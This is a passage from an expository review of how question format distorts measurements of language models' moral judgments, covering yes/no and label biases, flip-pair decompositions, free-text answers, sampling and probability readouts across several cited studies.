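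Scores rose by similar amounts in small and large models. The gains ranged from 16.8 to 20.8 points across all 13 models, with Gemma 3 4B gaining 19.3 and Qwen 3.5 9B gaining 17.1. Narrow criteria seem to lower every model's score by about the same amount, unlike the requirement to answer 1 or 2 in the grammar tests. The four older models with the largest gaps were not among the 13, so nobody knows how much of their low essay scores comes from the wording of the criteria.

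## Does a forced choice give the same verdict as an answer in the model's own words?

In most moral tests, the model gives only a verdict, usually a yes, a no or a letter. Real dilemmas have no agreed answer, so researchers check whether a model gives the same verdict on equivalent versions of one question. Even recent models often fail this check in forced-choice formats. When they answer in a sentence of their own, they nearly always give a verdict if the question calls for a decision. That verdict tends to match the average of a carefully balanced set of forced choices, but a single forced-choice question is much less reliable.

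### "No" to leaving and "no" to staying

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the result with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The dilemma can be worded as "Do you leave the meeting to help?" or "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Language models typically answer "no" to both, which is a contradiction because you have to do one or the other.

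Asking in both directions separates two biases that look the same in a single question. Someone with an omission bias prefers not to act, so they answer "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying. This position is consistent, though it may be mistaken, and people often hold it. Someone with a yes-no bias answers "no" both times. Cheung and colleagues found both biases in most of the models, while their human participants showed only an omission bias, and a weaker one. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, according to 404 Media, reversing the question shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7.

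Omission bias can also mislead researchers if the altruistic option in their questions never requires action. 404 Media gives the example of a job that you hate but that helps many people. In such questions, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing. A test with only questions like "Do you stay?" would have made the models look almost perfectly altruistic.

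To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version tuned for chat, and Centaur, which was tuned on data from psychology experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). Only the chat version showed strong omission and yes-no biases, so they conclude that the biases likely come from tuning models for chatbot use. The comparison covers one model family, and a base model that answered almost at random would also show no bias. But Centaur was tuned too and did not show strong biases, which makes their explanation more plausible.

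### When the label decides

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg re-examined an earlier study by Takemoto. He had given models a version of the Moral Machine task, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and one of two groups must die. He asked which case was better for autonomous driving and told the models to reply with only "Case 1" or "Case 2".

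Oh and Demberg first repeated the test on Llama-2 7B with 50,000 pairs of cases and got virtually the same results as Takemoto. The model seemed to favour saving larger groups, the elderly, people of high status, the physically fit and men. Then they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" and changed nothing else. The model now chose (B) almost every time it gave a valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

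A model that always answered "Case 1" appeared to have moral preferences because Takemoto's program had not distributed the cases evenly. If it had, the model would have shown no preferences. Case 1 was the option associated with saving more characters in 6,256 of 8,342 relevant pairs (75%), so the model appeared to favor saving more lives. Similar imbalances made it appear to favor saving pets, old people and men.

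Oh and Demberg balanced the cases and tested several models again. The table shows, for four of them, how often changing one part of the format made the model choose a different case, and how often the model gave the same answer to all 16 versions of the prompt.

| Model | Labels exchanged (%) | Texts exchanged (%) | (A)/(B) labels (%) | Same answer in all 16 versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 65.0 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 0 |
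| Mistral 7B | 10.0 | 78.2 | 38.3 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8 | 43.1 | 36.4 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.7 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 12.61 |

A model that guessed at random would change about half its answers in each of the first three columns. The largest model does best overall, but swapping the labels still changes more than a third of its answers.

The cause of such changes is hard to identify, as Mistral's row shows. Its results fit a preference for whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second, better than the preference for a particular label that Oh and Demberg infer. A model that always chose the label "Case 2" would switch to the other text whenever the labels changed places, but Mistral did so only 10% of the time. A model that chose by position would ignore the labels and switch when the texts changed places.

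Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. But they also report high accuracy across prompt variations in cases without conflicting values, which allows a milder explanation. If a model has only a slight preference in a dilemma, a small effect of the format may be enough to change its answer, while the same effect would not change its answer in a clear case.

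### Taking a yes/no answer apart

Testing this explanation requires measuring the leaning and the pulls separately. Huang (2026) did so in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Some models ran with several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials.

The basic unit is a flip pair, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" asked about the same act. Let *p*(+) be the share of answers that favour the act when "yes" means favouring it, and *p*(−) the share that favour it when "no" does. Two simple sums then separate the model's stance from its bias:

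*z* = *p*(+) + *p*(−) − 1

*b* = *p*(+) − *p*(−)

The stance *z* runs from −1 (always against the act) to +1 (always in favour). The contrast *b* is zero if the two answers agree, positive if the model leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no". Three invented models illustrate both measures.

| Invented model | "Yes" to "Do you approve?" = *p*(+) | "No" to "Do you oppose?" = *p*(−) | *z* | *b* |
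|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in favour | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Mixed | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.50 |

A researcher would report 30% support for the act after asking the mixed model only whether it approves, but 80% support after asking only whether it opposes. Together, the two results show that the model leans slightly in favour of the act and has a strong tendency to answer "no".

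The same value of *b* could come from a preference for the word "no", a preference for the option printed second, or a tendency to deny whatever the question proposes. In an ordinary yes/no question, answering "no" fits all three. Huang separates them by also reversing the printed order and changing the answer labels, so that every combination occurs.

Suppose the model must reply K or M, and three biases add together: −0.3 from a preference for the letter M, −0.2 from a preference for the second option, and +0.4 from a tendency to affirm the question. Each row below is a complete flip pair.

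| Letter for the affirmative answer | Position of the affirmative answer | Sum of pulls | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | First | −0.3 − 0.2 + 0.4 | −0.1 |
| K | Second | −0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 | +0.3 |
| M | First | +0.3 − 0.2 + 0.4 | +0.5 |
| M | Second | +0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 | +0.9 |

Running only the top row would show almost no bias. Averaging all four rows cancels the pulls of letter and position and leaves +0.4, the model's tendency to affirm, which Huang calls verdict attachment. If "yes" and "no" were the only labels, reversing their order would not expose this tendency, because "yes" would always accompany the affirmative verdict. Real pulls can also interact, which this example ignores.

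In two of the tested models, apparent bias was a poor guide to verdict attachment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had an apparent bias of −0.91, close to that of a machine that always answers "no", but nearly all of it came from word and position. GPT-5.6-Luna had an apparent bias of only −0.08, which an ordinary flip test would count as good, but its verdict attachment was +0.42. That attachment also appeared when Huang used other sets of labels.

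Sonnet's average *b* of −0.91 also limits what anyone can learn from its plain yes/no answers. For any flip pair, the sizes of *z* and *b* can't add up to more than 1, so its average stance can be at most 0.09 in either direction, however strongly the model favours or rejects an act when asked in another way. Averaging the two questions removes the bias but leaves very little of a verdict to measure.

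### Why close cases change most

Huang also asked the models for graded ratings of each dilemma, without any yes/no answer, and used them to estimate a stance *θ*. He then modelled the flip pair as a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns a leaning into a probability:

*p*(±) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*θ* ± *m*) / *s*])

Here *m* is the model's susceptibility to the wording, and *s* determines how sharply its verdicts follow its stance. When *s* is small, even a slight leaning produces the same verdict almost every time.

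An invented model with *m* = −0.2 and *s* = 0.2 shows how a strong leaning can hide susceptibility to wording. On a dilemma where the model has no leaning (*θ* = 0), it favours the act 27% of the time in one wording and 73% in the other, so *b* is −0.46. When it clearly favours the act (*θ* = 0.8), the figures are 95% and 99%, and *b* shrinks to −0.04 even though the model is just as susceptible.

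Huang found that the paired answers agreed on dilemmas where a model had a clear preference and disagreed where it was close to a tie. A small bias can therefore mean different things. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near its tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no susceptibility on the word or position measure, so it seems robust there. Gemini 3 Flash also looked unbiased, but it was near its tie on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests that a pull towards "no" and a pull towards the first option offset each other.

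This supports the milder reading of Oh and Demberg's results. We would expect a model that has leanings but also responds to format to show label effects in hard dilemmas and high accuracy in easy cases. This doesn't prove that the older models they tested worked this way. Whatever the reason, a model is a poor adviser on close questions if the order of two options overrides its leanings.

### Answers in a sentence

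Huang's remedy is to collect answers in the model's own words about what it would do. A separate model then records which course each answer chose. Models rarely hedged. Judges from two model families both found a commitment to one course in 97.5% of the 23,035 free-text answers Huang collected from 21 of the 23 configurations.

The two judge families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the answer committed to a choice, and in the 22,471 cases where both found a commitment, they never recorded opposite choices. Reordering the judge's options or giving them neutral labels did not reverse any recorded choice.

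Agreement between judges shows that the free-text answers are clear, but a clear answer could still misstate the model's stance. The better evidence is that the answers match both the graded ratings and the stance from the balanced forced choices, with a median correlation across dilemmas of 0.87 in each case. So the forced choices did reflect the model's leaning, once Huang had averaged over enough versions to cancel the pulls.

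The large number of trials makes the study look broader than it is. It ran about 2,900 trials for each dilemma in each configuration, so chance variation in the answers is a minor problem, but the main analyses rest on at most 18 dilemmas. For a single configuration, a correlation of 0.87 across 18 dilemmas has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.95. The models may also have seen these familiar dilemmas in training, which could make their free answers clearer and more consistent than they would be on a new one. One of the judge families comes from a company that also made several of the tested models. As Huang acknowledges, agreement between formats does not establish moral competence.

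### How tightly must the answer be constrained?

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, tested a wider range of formats on up to 105 short stories, many with clear answers. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages. A model might have to answer with a free sentence, a sentence beginning with a verdict word such as "wrong", a sentence beginning with "yes" or "no", or a letter that stands for a written-out statement. They asked about each story in both directions ("wrong?" and "right?") and averaged the results.

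For plain questions, restricting the form of the answer made little difference to which stories a model condemned. The median correlation with free sentences was 0.92 for answers given as letters and 0.93 for sentences that had to begin with a verdict word. When a reply began with "yes" or "no", the profile based on that word alone had a correlation of 0.99 with the profile based on the whole sentence.

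Correlations this high are easier to get with these stories than with Huang's dilemmas, because all the models condemn the clear violations and accept the harmless acts. Even the answers of two different models in the same language correlate at 0.81. After Huang and colleagues removed what the models had in common, the median correlations between formats that agreed well ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. Two formats may therefore give the same verdict on theft but different results on how the models' views differ.

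Despite this agreement, the models still had answering biases. In every combination of model and language, answers to plain questions leaned towards "no", with an average of −0.11. This measure is half the difference between the two wordings, so the average is −0.22 on the scale of Huang's *b*. Models also preferred the second of two listed statements and the statement that repeated the term in the question. Reversing the options corrects for position but not for the preference for the repeated term, so a fair test has to reverse the question as well.

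The yes-or-no format failed badly with negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no". In Japanese, "hai" (yes) in reply to a neutral negative question confirms the negative. A scoring program that always counts "yes" as affirming the term in the question will misclassify some of these answers. Huang and colleagues compared such a program with a model that judged the whole sentence. Their classifications differed for 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

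Yet the sentences that followed the misread words agreed with free answers to the same stories at 0.94, so the verdicts had hardly changed. Some of the apparent moral inconsistency in yes/no tests can therefore come from the scoring, and a researcher can detect this by reading the rest of the answer.

Free sentences had the disadvantage of producing more extreme scores, meaning that all the usable replies favoured the same verdict. This happened in 81% of combinations of story, model and language, compared with 49% for lettered statements. The letters also preserved more of what was distinctive about each model. When Huang and colleagues removed the common pattern and looked for each profile's closest match, it was the same model in another language for 39 of 48 profiles with letters, but only 15 with free sentences. They suggest that free sentences contain too little gradation, though they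 haven't established this. A model that leans slightly towards "wrong" may write "It was wrong" every time, just as a model that is certain would.

### Everyday dilemmas without a list of verdicts

Huang's free-text question still requires the model to choose a course of action, but someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot may not ask for a choice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, studied such cases using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was at fault.

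In the structured formats, four models had to choose a category: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or more information is needed. In the unstructured format, the models received only the post, and GPT-4.1-mini later sorted each reply into a category. This part of the study used 1,200 original and altered posts and produced 14,400 evaluations.

Two structured formats gave the same verdict in only 67.6% of cases, and all three formats, including the unstructured one, agreed in 35.7%. If both figures cover the same cases, the unstructured reply matched the structured verdict in only 53% of the cases where the two structured formats agreed.

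That looks far worse than Huang's result, but much of the difference may come from how the replies were classified. When two people classified 100 of the unstructured replies, they agreed on the exact category only 66.1% of the time, though they agreed 88.7% of the time on the simpler question of whether the narrator was at fault. Even a perfectly consistent model would look unstable if readers couldn't agree on what its answers meant. Huang's judges had a simpler task, because the question asked the model to choose a course of action and they only had to identify which of two it chose.

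Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also sampled equal numbers of cases from four verdict categories, based on GPT-4.1's initial judgments. Their wider results show that verdicts of "no one at fault" are the most likely to change, so the balanced sample probably contains more unstable cases than the forum does. For the same reason, we can't directly compare the disagreement between formats with the 7.5% of verdicts that changed after small edits to the posts in the full set, or the 24.3% that changed after a shift in narrative perspective.

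Even so, two structured formats disagreed on almost a third of cases, and the sorting of free text can't explain this because both produced explicit verdicts. The formats differed in where the instructions appeared and whether the explanation came before the verdict. Some of the disagreement is ordinary variation, since models changed their verdicts on 4% to 13% of cases when asked the same question again. The rest suggests that it is hard to choose between five categories with unclear boundaries, even though they allow a more precise answer than yes or no.

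### What happens to undecided answers?

A yes/no question forces an undecided model to pick a side. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* shows how many answers this can affect. The researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times for advice on the trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. They also asked about the footbridge version, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it.

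| GPT-4o's advice | Yes (%) | No (%) | Neither (%) | Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 41.5 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 1.7 |
| Push the man | 0 | 89.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |

In the lever case, the answers that avoided a clear verdict could decide which side has the majority. If a forced choice turned them all into "yes", support for pulling the lever would rise to 67.6%. If it turned them all into "no", opposition would reach 56.8%. Discarding them, along with the refusals, would give 57% support. In the footbridge case, the majority verdict is "no" however the researcher treats the unclear answers and refusals.

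Oh and Demberg had the same problem with Llama-2, which often replied that it could not choose because both cases involved deaths. They consider this a good response in principle, but had to leave it out of the analysis because their method needs a choice. To reduce such replies, they added an instruction never to start with "I". The model then gave a different answer from the original 87% of the time with case labels and 97% with (A) and (B). With (A) and (B), all its valid answers were "(B)", so forcing a choice had revealed a habit of picking one label rather than a moral verdict.

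An explicit middle option, such as "neither", would let a model express indecision without refusing. The evidence for its effect is indirect, since the trolley answers were free text and the change in Reddit categories altered more than the number of options. A direct test would present the same question with and without "neither" and check whether the remaining verdicts stay the same. It would also have to vary the order of the options, because a model might choose the middle one for its position or its cautious tone.

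The missing middle option is also a reason to doubt flip pairs. Someone with no opinion about an act can honestly say that they neither approve of it nor oppose it. Huang's analysis treats approving and opposing as complements, so it would count those two answers as a bias towards "no". This problem is worse near a tie, where such answers are most natural and where he found the largest splits.

Neutrality can't explain his main examples, though. A neutral judge would reject both questions regardless of the labels or their order, while Sonnet 4.5's bias came almost entirely from word and position. GPT-5.6-Luna's hidden tendency was to affirm both questions, the opposite of what a neutral judge would do. The objection also doesn't apply to the roommate example, because everyone on the call must either leave or stay.

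### Ratings instead of yes or no

A rating scale allows middle answers and shows how strongly a model leans. Researchers sometimes try to measure this strength by asking a yes/no question many times, treating 90% "yes" as stronger approval than 60%. Huang's results suggest that this is risky when comparing models. His estimates of *s*, which governs how sharply a model's verdicts follow its stance, ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. With no wording bias, two models with the same slight leaning of *θ* = 0.1 would give the same rating, but the one with the lower *s* would answer "yes" 97% of the time and the one with the higher *s* 53%.

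Two models may use the rating scale differently, so a 7 from one may express no more approval than a 6 from another, and Huang warns against assuming common units. Comparisons within one model are safer, and for a single model the ratings, free-text answers and balanced forced choices broadly agree on which acts it favours more. The correlation of 0.87 doesn't show whether they also agree on how much the model favours each act, because it would be the same if every rating were one point higher. The models' ratings also varied somewhat with the form of the rating question, so removing the yes/no answer did not remove all dependence on format.

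### Which format demands less?

In Hu and Frank's non-moral experiments, forced choice was the easier format because the model did not have to produce the answer itself. For recent chat models giving moral verdicts, forced choice seems to be the harder format. These models can easily write one sentence about what to do, but a single yes/no or lettered question introduces biases that can override a slight leaning, and in Sonnet 4.5 they overrode almost everything.

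The two results are compatible because the tests differ in how they elicit and score answers, as well as in subject. Hu and Frank read forced choices from the probabilities that base models gave to complete answers. The moral tests mostly make chat models generate a "yes" or a letter, so the model must also translate its verdict into the required symbol. Hu and Frank could also count correct answers, whereas the dilemma studies measure consistency, which can be high even when the verdicts are wrong.

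The advantage of free text also depends on the question. It is strong when the model must decide between two courses of action and a reader only has to identify which one it chose. It largely disappears when the model comments freely on a quarrel and a reader must sort the comment into five kinds of blame, because the reader's sorting can distort the score as much as making the model pick a category would.

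It is still unclear whether small models give the same verdict in both formats. Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B did very badly with labelled options, but Oh and Demberg did not test whether the models' verdicts would be steadier in a free sentence. Huang tested only frontier models. A small model might state a choice easily, or it might write something too vague to classify, as the low essay scores of older small models suggest. Asking for one sentence instead of an essay would at least make the comparison fairer.

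## What do a model's probabilities show that asking it does not?

Unlike a single answer, a model's probabilities show how strongly it favoured that answer and which others were nearly as likely. In tests of grammar, they have also revealed knowledge that direct questions did not.

Asking a model moral questions and measuring its probabilities can give very different results. In *HISTOIRESMORALES*, Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) gave the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral thousands of short English stories. When they asked it which of two actions to take, it chose the moral one about 94% of the time. When they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two versions of each story, the moral version was more probable only 46% of the time. To explain this gap, we need to separate three measurements that researchers all describe as probabilities.

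### Three measurements

The likelihood of a sentence is the probability a model gives to a ready-made text, such as a description of an act. To correct for length, researchers often divide the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens, *n*:

average log-probability = (1/*n*) Σ log P(*wᵢ* | *c*, *w₁…wᵢ₋₁*)

Some report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to minus this average, so a lower perplexity means a more likely text. The result depends on which tokens the average includes. Suppose a story opens with 40 tokens whose log-probabilities add up to −60, and a researcher compares three endings.

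| Ending | Tokens | Sum for the ending | Average over the ending | Average over the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | −8 | −1.60 | −1.51 |
| Medium | 10 | −10 | −1.00 | −1.40 |
| Long | 20 | −22 | −1.10 | −1.37 |

The ending that scores higher depends on the scoring method. Summing the log-probabilities of an ending's tokens favors the short ending, and averaging them over the ending corrects for that. Averaging over the whole story gives the long ending an advantage, because the ending's tokens are easier to predict than the opening's and a longer ending adds more of them to the average.

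First-token probability requires a question, such as one with options A and B. The researcher reads the probability of each label as the first token of the reply and usually compares only the two labels:

share of A = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

This is how "No" got 60% in the example about Ethan, although other tokens had half of the total probability.

Sampling estimates a probability by counting replies. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* used it in 2023 for a survey called MoralChoice, with 687 clear-cut and 680 ambiguous scenarios. The researchers wanted the total probability of all replies *s* to a question *x* that choose an action *a*, whatever their wording:

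P(*a* | *x*) = Σ P(*s* | *x*), summed over every reply *s* that chooses *a*

Nobody can list all these replies, so the researchers drew *M* of them, used a set of rules to match each one to an action, and counted:

estimate of P(*a* | *x*) = number of replies that choose *a* / *M*

One study drew 5 replies for each wording of a question in clear-cut scenarios and 10 in ambiguous ones. If 7 of 10 replies favor telling a white lie, the estimated probability of that choice is 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.14, so the true probability could easily be 0.5. A reply with a probability of 1% will be missing from ten draws about 90% of the time, but reading the model's probabilities directly would show it.

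Temperature controls how random a model's sampled answers are. Sampling reproduces the model's own probabilities only at a temperature of 1, the setting used for MoralChoice. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between probabilities. At 0.3, which Leteno and colleagues used for Mistral's answers, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes about 79–21.

MoralChoice also averaged over six versions of each question, made from three templates and two orders of the options. An average of 0.5 can come from a model that splits evenly between the two actions in all six versions, or from one that always picks an action in three versions and never in the other three. This distinction helps explain why the six smallest models in the survey looked so uncertain on clear-cut cases. Three of them, all from OpenAI, strongly favored one answer within each version but changed answers between versions.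 The other three, from Google and BigScience, were fairly consistent across versions but uncertain in every one. So at least some of the apparent moral uncertainty in the OpenAI models came from the format of the question.

The treatment of refusals can also make a model look uncertain. When a model gave no valid reply to one version of a question, the researchers entered a probability of 0.5, the same value an evenly split model would get.

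### Where the case for probabilities comes from

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared direct readouts of a model's probabilities with prompts on four language tasks.

| Task | Direct readout | What the prompt asks |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Probability of a sentence's true last word | Which word should come next |
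| Word comparison | Whether "arrow" or "interview" is likelier after "The archer released the" | Which of the two words is likelier |
| Sentence judgment | Whether "Every child has studied" is likelier than "Every child have studied" | Whether each sentence, shown alone, is good English |
| Sentence comparison | The same as for sentence judgment | Which of the two sentences is better, 1 or 2 |

They tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. For each task they wrote three prompts that departed to different degrees from simply continuing the sentence.

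Hu and Levy also used probabilities to measure the model's replies to prompts. In the sentence judgment task, for example, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the question. The two methods therefore differed in the text the model had to continue, not in whether the researchers used probabilities or generated words. Likewise, a first-token readout in a moral test removes the need to write an answer but leaves the other demands of the question in place.

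Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted words best when given an instruction. Prompts worked better when they showed both sentences together rather than one at a time, at least for models that scored above chance. Results from prompts also agreed less with the direct readings as the task and the prompt became less like ordinary word prediction.

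Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar correctly does not prove that it lacks grammatical knowledge. They suggested that if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models, competence lies in the probabilities of sentences and performance in the replies to prompts. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued against such a distinction. A person who makes a mistake can correct it with more time, but a model always computes the same probabilities from the same text, so in his view its behavior directly reflects its competence. Hu and Levy answer that a model may have the relevant information in one set of probabilities and be unable to use it to answer a question.

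Their evidence was limited because they gave the models no worked examples and did not test chat models. In a small follow-up in Mandarin, GPT-3.5 scored 80% on sentence comparison when prompted but only 60% by direct readout. They suggested that a model trained mainly for English may have needed the extra Chinese text in the prompt. Prompting also beat direct readout for some larger models in later grammar tests, including Chen and Jumelet's tests of Gemma 4.

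### Why grammar is a special case

A sentence can be likely for reasons unrelated to grammar. In Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, the probability of a sentence *s* combines the probability of its message *m* with the chance that the writer expresses the message grammatically (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0):

P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) P(*g* | *m*) P(*m*), summed over all messages and both values of *g*

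The older model GPT-2, for instance, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". The first is ungrammatical, but people write about one moon much more often than about several.

Researchers deal with this by comparing two sentences with nearly the same message, only one of which is grammatical. Hu and colleagues found that models preferred the grammatical sentence in about 80% of such pairs. When they pooled the sentences instead of pairing them, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time on any measure they tried, where chance is 50%. Critics have taken such overlap in scores as a sign that models don't grasp grammar. Hu and colleagues reply that the overlap is expected when messages differ in probability.

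Their work concerns grammar only, but it points to a problem for moral tests. "Todd answers his parents' call" and "Todd ignores his parents' call" are both grammatical but differ in message. The moral difference is part of that message, so a researcher can't change whether the act is right while holding the message constant. If the model gives "ignores" a higher probability, it may be predicting what people in Todd's position tend to do, or what writers tend to have them do.

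### Likely endings and moral endings

Leteno and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their dataset is a French version of Moral Stories, an English collection of 12,000 short narratives. Each one states a norm, a situation and a character's intention, followed by a moral and an immoral action. In one story, the norm is that it is hurtful not to answer a parent's phone calls, and Todd wants to go to a bar with his friends. He either answers the call and promises to call back, or ignores it.

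They calculated the perplexity of each story with each action. Separately, they showed chat models both actions and asked which they would choose.

| Model | Language | Moral version likelier (%) | Moral action chosen when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | English | 46.25 | 93.78 |
| Mistral 7B | French | 49.34 | 83.59 |
| CroissantLLM 1.3B | English | 49.25 | No usable answers |
| CroissantLLM 1.3B | French | 50.25 | No usable answers |
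| Llama 3.1 8B | English | Not tested | 97.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | French | Not tested | 97.24 |

The two methods even give opposite results for the effect of language. Mistral looks slightly more moral in French when judged by likelihood, but clearly more moral in English when judged by its answers.

Bad labels can't explain why the likelihoods are so close to 50%. Four French annotators checked a sample of 500 items, and a majority rejected the label for only 1% of the moral actions and 4.2% of the immoral ones. Length matters somewhat more, because the perplexities cover the whole story, which can favor a longer ending, as in the invented example above. When Leteno and colleagues scored the stories by log-likelihood instead, Mistral's English result rose to 51.16% without a length correction and 50.97% with one. With 12,000 stories, sampling error is about one percentage point either way,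 so these small preferences are probably real, but their direction depends on the formula. Across both models, their base versions and both languages, the log-likelihood scores ranged from 48.6% to 58.4%, still far below the scores on the direct question.

Asking the model has weaknesses too. The published prompt lists the moral action as Option 1, so a model that favored the first option would score well, although Leteno and colleagues say they made sure the order did not affect the decision. The prompt also states the norm, which could reveal the answer. But without the norm, Mistral still chose the moral action in 91.69% of the English stories and 82.97% of the French ones, so it was not just matching an action to a stated rule.

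A further experiment suggests that the base version of Mistral could already tell moral endings from immoral ones. Leteno and colleagues trained it on pairs of endings to prefer either the moral or the immoral one, then measured perplexity on 3,500 other stories. Training on 84 pairs had a visible effect, and after 840 pairs the model preferred the chosen kind almost every time. Such fast learning would be surprising if the model had not already been able to tell them apart, though it could also have picked up a difference in style. The model could learn either preference, so the experiment gives no sign that it firmly favored moral endings. The results do suggest that a model can distinguish the two kinds of ending even when the likelihood is near 50%.

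Likelihoods are available for every story, even when a model doesn't answer the direct question, though that doesn't mean they measure moral judgment. CroissantLLM continued the text instead of choosing an action, so the direct question could not measure its choices. Llama refused to answer for an average of 29 English and 116 French stories per run when the prompt included the norm, and for more when it didn't.

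### Completing "is morally"

Instead of comparing two acts, a researcher can describe an act and measure the probability of a verdict on it. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, did this with 14 open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. One of their prompts reads "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", and its counterpart replaces "Mocking" with "Comforting". They added up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "right" and "acceptable", and subtracted those of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong":

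*S* = Σ P(positive words) − Σ P(negative words)

The model's judgment of a pair is then *S* for the better act minus *S* for the worse one. Taking this difference removes much of the effect of how common the verdict words are, because a model that tends to continue "is morally" with "wrong" whatever comes before it gives both acts lower scores.

The method still depends on the frame, the fixed text around the description. After "Mocking a crying child at the playground is", a writer could continue with "a", "not" or "something", none of which is a verdict. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, Liga and colleagues found that the model put only 2% to 16% of its next-token probability on evaluative words when the frame lacked "morally". They then added two sentences before the description, calling a sunny day at the beach good and a flat tire on the highway bad, which raised the share to between 31% and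 63%.

Such a change can make the same leaning look much stronger. Suppose that for some act 80% of the evaluative probability goes to negative words and 20% to positive ones. If evaluative words have 10% of the total probability, *S* is 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06. If they have 50%, *S* is 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30, five times as large. The natural logarithm of the ratio of negative to positive probability is 1.39 in both cases. Liga and colleagues use such a log ratio in some analyses where the answer words have little probability. But their main score is *S*, and they drop pairs whose *S* values differ by less than 0.02. A poor frame could therefore exclude cases on which the model does have a leaning.

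The two added sentences act like worked examples, because they show the model that the text is about to evaluate something. So a probability readout can have auxiliary demands too. Even without a question to interpret, the model must infer from the context that a verdict should come next.

It is also unclear how specifically moral the verdict is. In each model, Liga and colleagues located ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that strongly affected its moral completions. These heads had as large a share in judgments about imprudence, bad manners, poor craftsmanship and weak evidence as in moral judgments. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio between the two shares was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). The models did have information about the kind of norm involved, since when prompted to say what a case was a matter of, they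 gave the highest probability to the standard that human annotators had chosen 81% to 92% of the time. But a completion such as "wrong" seems to come largely from a general capacity for evaluation.

The same heads also affected answers to direct questions. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an established benchmark, removing them reduced the difference in answers between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. Completions and direct questions therefore seem to rely partly on the same heads, which makes it less likely that probabilities reveal a separate and more genuine set of moral views.

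### Are probabilities the truer measure?

Base models learn to predict the next word, so for this task their probabilities are the ability itself. Asking a model about the next word can only add a chance of error. Hu and Levy therefore treat the probabilities as the ground truth for word prediction.

No similar argument works for moral judgment. A model trained to predict text has to learn what people do, what they write about, and what they approve of, and these often differ. Most drivers stop at red lights, but few write about it, while murder is rare in life and common in novels. A model may therefore give a high probability to a sentence describing a murder in a crime story without treating murder as acceptable.

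Verdict sentences come closer to what a moral test should measure, but typicality affects their probabilities too. People seldom write that comforting a crying child is morally right, because nobody doubts it. They are more likely to use the phrase "is morally" for contested or shocking acts, which could raise the probability of a negative verdict after that phrase, whatever the act. Comparing two similar acts reduces this problem but does not remove it if people write about one far more often than the other.

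A chat model's answers also come from next-token probabilities, and its training may have taught it to repeat the verdicts that people like to hear. These are fair reasons to doubt that the answers are the model's real views, but they are not reasons to rely on the likelihood of an act instead. The probabilities after "Which action would you choose?" at least concern a choice between actions, while those in the middle of a story about Todd concern what happens next.

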